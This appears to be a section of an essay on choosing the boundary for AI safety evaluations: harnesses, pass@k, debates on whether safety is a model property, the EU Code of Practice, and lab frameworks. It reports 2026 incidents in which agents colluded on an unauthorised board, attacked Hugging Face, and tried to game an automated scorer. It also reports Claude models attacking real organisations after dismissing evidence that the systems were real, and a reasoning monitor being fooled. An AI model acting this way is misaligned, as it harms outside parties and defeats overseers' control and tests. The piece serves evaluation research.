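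An assessor who builds the strongest harness she can will still find only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because someone may later build a better harness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, notes that OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

Some scores implicitly include a harness. A model's pass@k score is the share of tasks it gets right at least once in k attempts. In the server example, where each proposal is right with probability 0.6, the model's pass@3 score is 0.936, which is also how often the server recovers with the checker in place. The score therefore measures the model together with something that can pick out a right answer. For repair commands, a test copy of the server can do this. For a laboratory procedure, someone might have to carry out every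 suggestion, so the same score could greatly overstate what a user would achieve.

Assessing the deployed system comes closest to predicting harm, because that is the system that affects people. However, the result applies only to the company that deployed the system, and only until someone changes the permissions. It also doesn't cover what happens if a thief copies the weights and runs them without the monitors.

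In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that developers underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of AI agents by concentrating on single models. They say a system has agency if it can act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They think a group can do all this better than its members, because the members react to each other, to people and to their surroundings. Their position paper describes how groups could do this but doesn't measure how often they do.

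The number of instances matters even if they never interact. Suppose one run in 10,000 starts to do something dangerous. An assessor who tests 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company that launches 30,000 runs has a 95% chance of it happening at least once. But testing thousands of instances together is expensive, and the assessor may not be able to tell from the outcome which of the model's behaviors caused the problem to spread.

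Including the training process in the boundary helps a developer find out whether a fault will return. Like the thermostat's designers, the training process may adapt even if its product doesn't. Suppose a developer corrects the model that deletes backups but keeps rewarding models in training for freeing as much space as possible. The next model will probably delete backups too. This boundary doesn't help the company with the server much, because it can't inspect the training and needs to know what the current model will do.

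### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

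Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone developing a bioweapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general. Someone spreading disinformation could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Developers can also review an account that has made hundreds of requests, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

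Testing would change as well. Because people can always misuse a model in some way, Narayanan and Kapoor would have testers find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has little to gain from showing that its own product can carry out an attack.

The essay is mainly about misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many other failures. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nudes. A safeguard in the model can therefore make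 sense even when the model lacks the context, as long as refusing the harmless requests does little harm.

Cullen O'Keefe argues in a short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the context of its use. He thinks choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't consider it useless to align models or test them for weaknesses, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

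The right boundary depends largely on whether the model has the information it would need to avoid the harm. A model that writes a phishing email usually lacks that information, but an agent that sees a folder labelled "backups" and deletes it to make space has it. Permissions could have prevented the deletion, but the model also used the information badly, and it might do so again in another harness. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for misuse but much weaker for the harms at issue in arguments about goal-directed AI.

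Safety engineers have long faced a similar choice. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls an assessment upstream if it examines a model's general capabilities before anyone has settled on a use, and downstream if it examines a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people. The same robot in a factory mostly endangers maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

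Engineers sometimes assess a component before they know how it will be used, but McDermid and colleagues find this difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor at each wheel, one at each front wheel plus one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing one actual design.

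They nevertheless see a use for upstream work. For example, a developer might find that a model becomes less reliable when its surroundings differ from its training data. Engineers putting the model in a self-driving car can then ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to cause accidents. McDermid and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of assessment in one safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One module would cover the general-purpose model and another the system around it. Translating a model's general weaknesses into specific hazards is still a research problem.

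This division of labour is close to O'Keefe's position, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it for most risks. How much safety developers can achieve inside the model remains in dispute. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly released models added little to the cybersecurity risk from automating the search for software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, in the company's High category for cybersecurity. The essay's judgement about the models of early 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the risks of releasing models this capable, and needs revisiting.

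### What the EU and developers require

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will start enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, which can include demanding access to a model or recalling it.

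The safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, but developers who sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the architecture and software that people may build the model into and the computing power available to it in use. Their tests must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and must match the expected use, for example by providing equivalent harnesses and tools. To decide what use to expect, developers look at their planned products and how people already use similar models.

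Before releasing a model, the Code requires a developer to report how it drew out the model's capabilities in each test. The developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full capability. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering the model safe would no longer hold. The Code therefore requires results for at least two boundaries, although it describes both risks as "stemming from the model".

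Groups of instances become relevant when developers identify possible sources of risk. The Code's list of these sources includes a tendency to collude with other AI systems, the ability to run many copies in parallel, and the level of human oversight.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight developers' practices with the Code's testing requirements. It recorded flexible limits on how much text a model could process in cybersecurity tests, and pass@5 scores in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both give the model more chances to succeed than a single short run would.

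Companies' own rules also combine boundaries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Under it, OpenAI assigns each model a capability level and then designs safeguards for its release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets risk tiers for loss of control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular Risk Reports and outside review of them. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

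### OpenAI's 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on difficult cybersecurity tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

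The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly 10% of all the work assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received assignments that traced back to it. The group reached milestones that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

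The project also outlasted individual runs. The agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with more computing power as its budget ran down, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). An assessor who watched either agent from start to finish would have seen only part of the project.

Single-instance scores could even have been misleading. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. The group mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that its members could pass tests they couldn't solve honestly. If the target variable had been success on the assigned test, an agent that took this risk would have looked less goal-directed when it was helping the group most.

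In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra writes that she had expected something much smaller, either a few agents breaking out separately or one agent starting several others. Instead, the investigators found at least six places where agents had been communicating. This makes it unlikely that the main board was a fluke that wouldn't have happened if the tests were repeated.

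An assessor could still have learned something useful from one instance. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. An assessor could have tested for this willingness by showing one instance a fake message board. But she would have had to think of the test, and she wouldn't have learned from it what 700 willing agents could achieve.

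OpenAI's set-up contributed too, since the company had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tests. OpenAI's response covered more than one boundary. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards.

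### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Later that month Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each incident involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with others, so drawing the boundary around a group of instances, which mattered in OpenAI's case, would have added little here.

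The mistake was about where the environment ended, which depends on how far the agent's actions reach. That is a matter of fact, whereas an analyst can choose where to divide the agent from its environment. A causal model of the test as Anthropic understood it would have had no arrow from the agent's commands to any real company. MEG is zero for a target that the decision can't affect, so an analyst using that model would have scored every outside company zero as a target, whatever the agent was doing to it.

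Anthropic at first located the failure mostly outside the model, describing the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

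The investigators reached this view partly by changing one thing at a time. They edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points in the original run. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. They also ran several models through a reconstruction of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

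The difference between 80% and 30% comes from the models, because the task was the same. Anthropic is cautious about the 30%, since the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. This suggests that the false edge doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour.

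Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the older Claude Opus 4.7 better than it fits Mythos 5. Mythos 5 dismissed considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, so its problem was not a lack of context. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and nobody had told it which systems it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

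A larger boundary that included the safeguards Anthropic ships with its products would have given a more reassuring result. Anthropic had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, as is usual when testing a model's capabilities. It later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

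McDermid and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which one cause defeats several defences at once, especially when one AI system guards another. Because of this risk, an assessor can't simply multiply the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs and a monitor is fooled in 10% of runs. If the two are independent, misbehaviour gets past the monitor in 3% of runs. If the monitor is fooled only by the reasoning that accompanies misbehaviour, misbehaviour gets past it in 10%. The assessor has to test the model and the monitor together to find out which case applies.

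Anthropic also examined the training process and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. The biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and adding more training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it. The company believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. These views are compatible, because either a closed connection or a more careful model could have prevented the harm.

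### Testing every realistic boundary

One possible rule is to assess every boundary that could realistically be deployed, report the worst result, and name the boundary beside each score. If $B$ is the set of these boundaries and $r_b$ is the chance of a particular harm from the arrangement within boundary $b$, the headline result is

$$
R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{b\in B} r_b
$$

This would stop an assessor from choosing whichever boundary gives the answer she wants, for example by reporting the server's 0.020 rather than its 0.455. Naming the boundary also helps readers see who could reduce the risk. To meet the one-boundary requirement, the assessor has to take the worst overall result from a single arrangement.

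The 2026 cases show that "could realistically be deployed" is too narrow. OpenAI didn't plan to deploy a group of 1,200 agents, and Anthropic didn't plan to connect its tests to the internet. The set $B$ should therefore include arrangements that could result from a mistake or the agents' own actions. For an agent with serious hacking ability, the assessor should at least test what happens when isolation fails, when a monitor fails, and when instances find a way to communicate. These failures can be simulated without exposing anyone else's systems.

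She also can't rely on testing only the largest arrangement. More tools usually make an arrangement more dangerous, while a good monitor or an attentive engineer makes it safer, so the worst result may come from an arrangement of intermediate size.

The most obvious drawback is the number of tests. Two versions of a model, four harnesses, three levels of permission and three group sizes, each with and without a monitor, give 144 arrangements. McDermid and colleagues had the same problem with the electric motor, but with far fewer combinations. The assessor can't reliably test each feature separately and add up the effects, because the harness experiments showed that the same harness can help one model and hold back another.

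Some shortcuts are reasonable. The European Commission's Code lets developers reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply, and exempts them from some requirements if a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. An assessor could also run a quick test on all 144 arrangements and study only the worst few in detail. This could miss a danger that appears only in long runs or large groups, as in OpenAI's case.

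Picking the arrangement with the worst result also exaggerates how often it causes harm. Suppose all 144 arrangements cause harm in exactly 5% of runs, and the assessor runs each one 100 times. There is about an 81% chance that at least one of them will cause harm in 11 or more of its runs, which is more than twice the true rate. She should run the worst arrangement again and report the rate from the new runs alone.

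Even an accurate worst result can be a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose 99% of a model's runs take place in an arrangement that causes serious harm once in a million runs, and the rest in one that causes it once in a thousand. The worst result is one in a thousand, but the average is about one in 91,000. A developer needs the worst result to decide which use to restrict, while an insurer who covers every use needs the average. The rule is useful for finding dangerous arrangements, but the assessor should also report how common each one is likely to be.

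False alarms are harder to avoid when the boundary includes people. Suppose a skilled hacker completes a harmful task in 40% of attempts with a chatbot and 38% without it. An agent working alone completes the same task in 10% of attempts, and its harness never completes it when coin flips replace the model. The rule would make 40% the main result, although the chatbot added only two percentage points and the model in the agent added ten.

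Because of this credit problem, the assessor should print each score beside the result with the AI removed or replaced by something random. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The 40% still matters to the hacker's victims, but the remedy is mostly to stop the hacker. Replacing one AI isn't always enough for a useful comparison. In OpenAI's case, the assessor would have had to replace all the agents with coin flips, because replacing only one would have left hundreds of others to carry on and changed little.

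Someone also has to decide which arrangements are realistic, and a developer has an incentive to leave out inconvenient ones. The Code generally requires outside evaluators as well as internal ones, which helps, but even honest assessors can overlook an arrangement. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added one and thinks other gaps probably remain.
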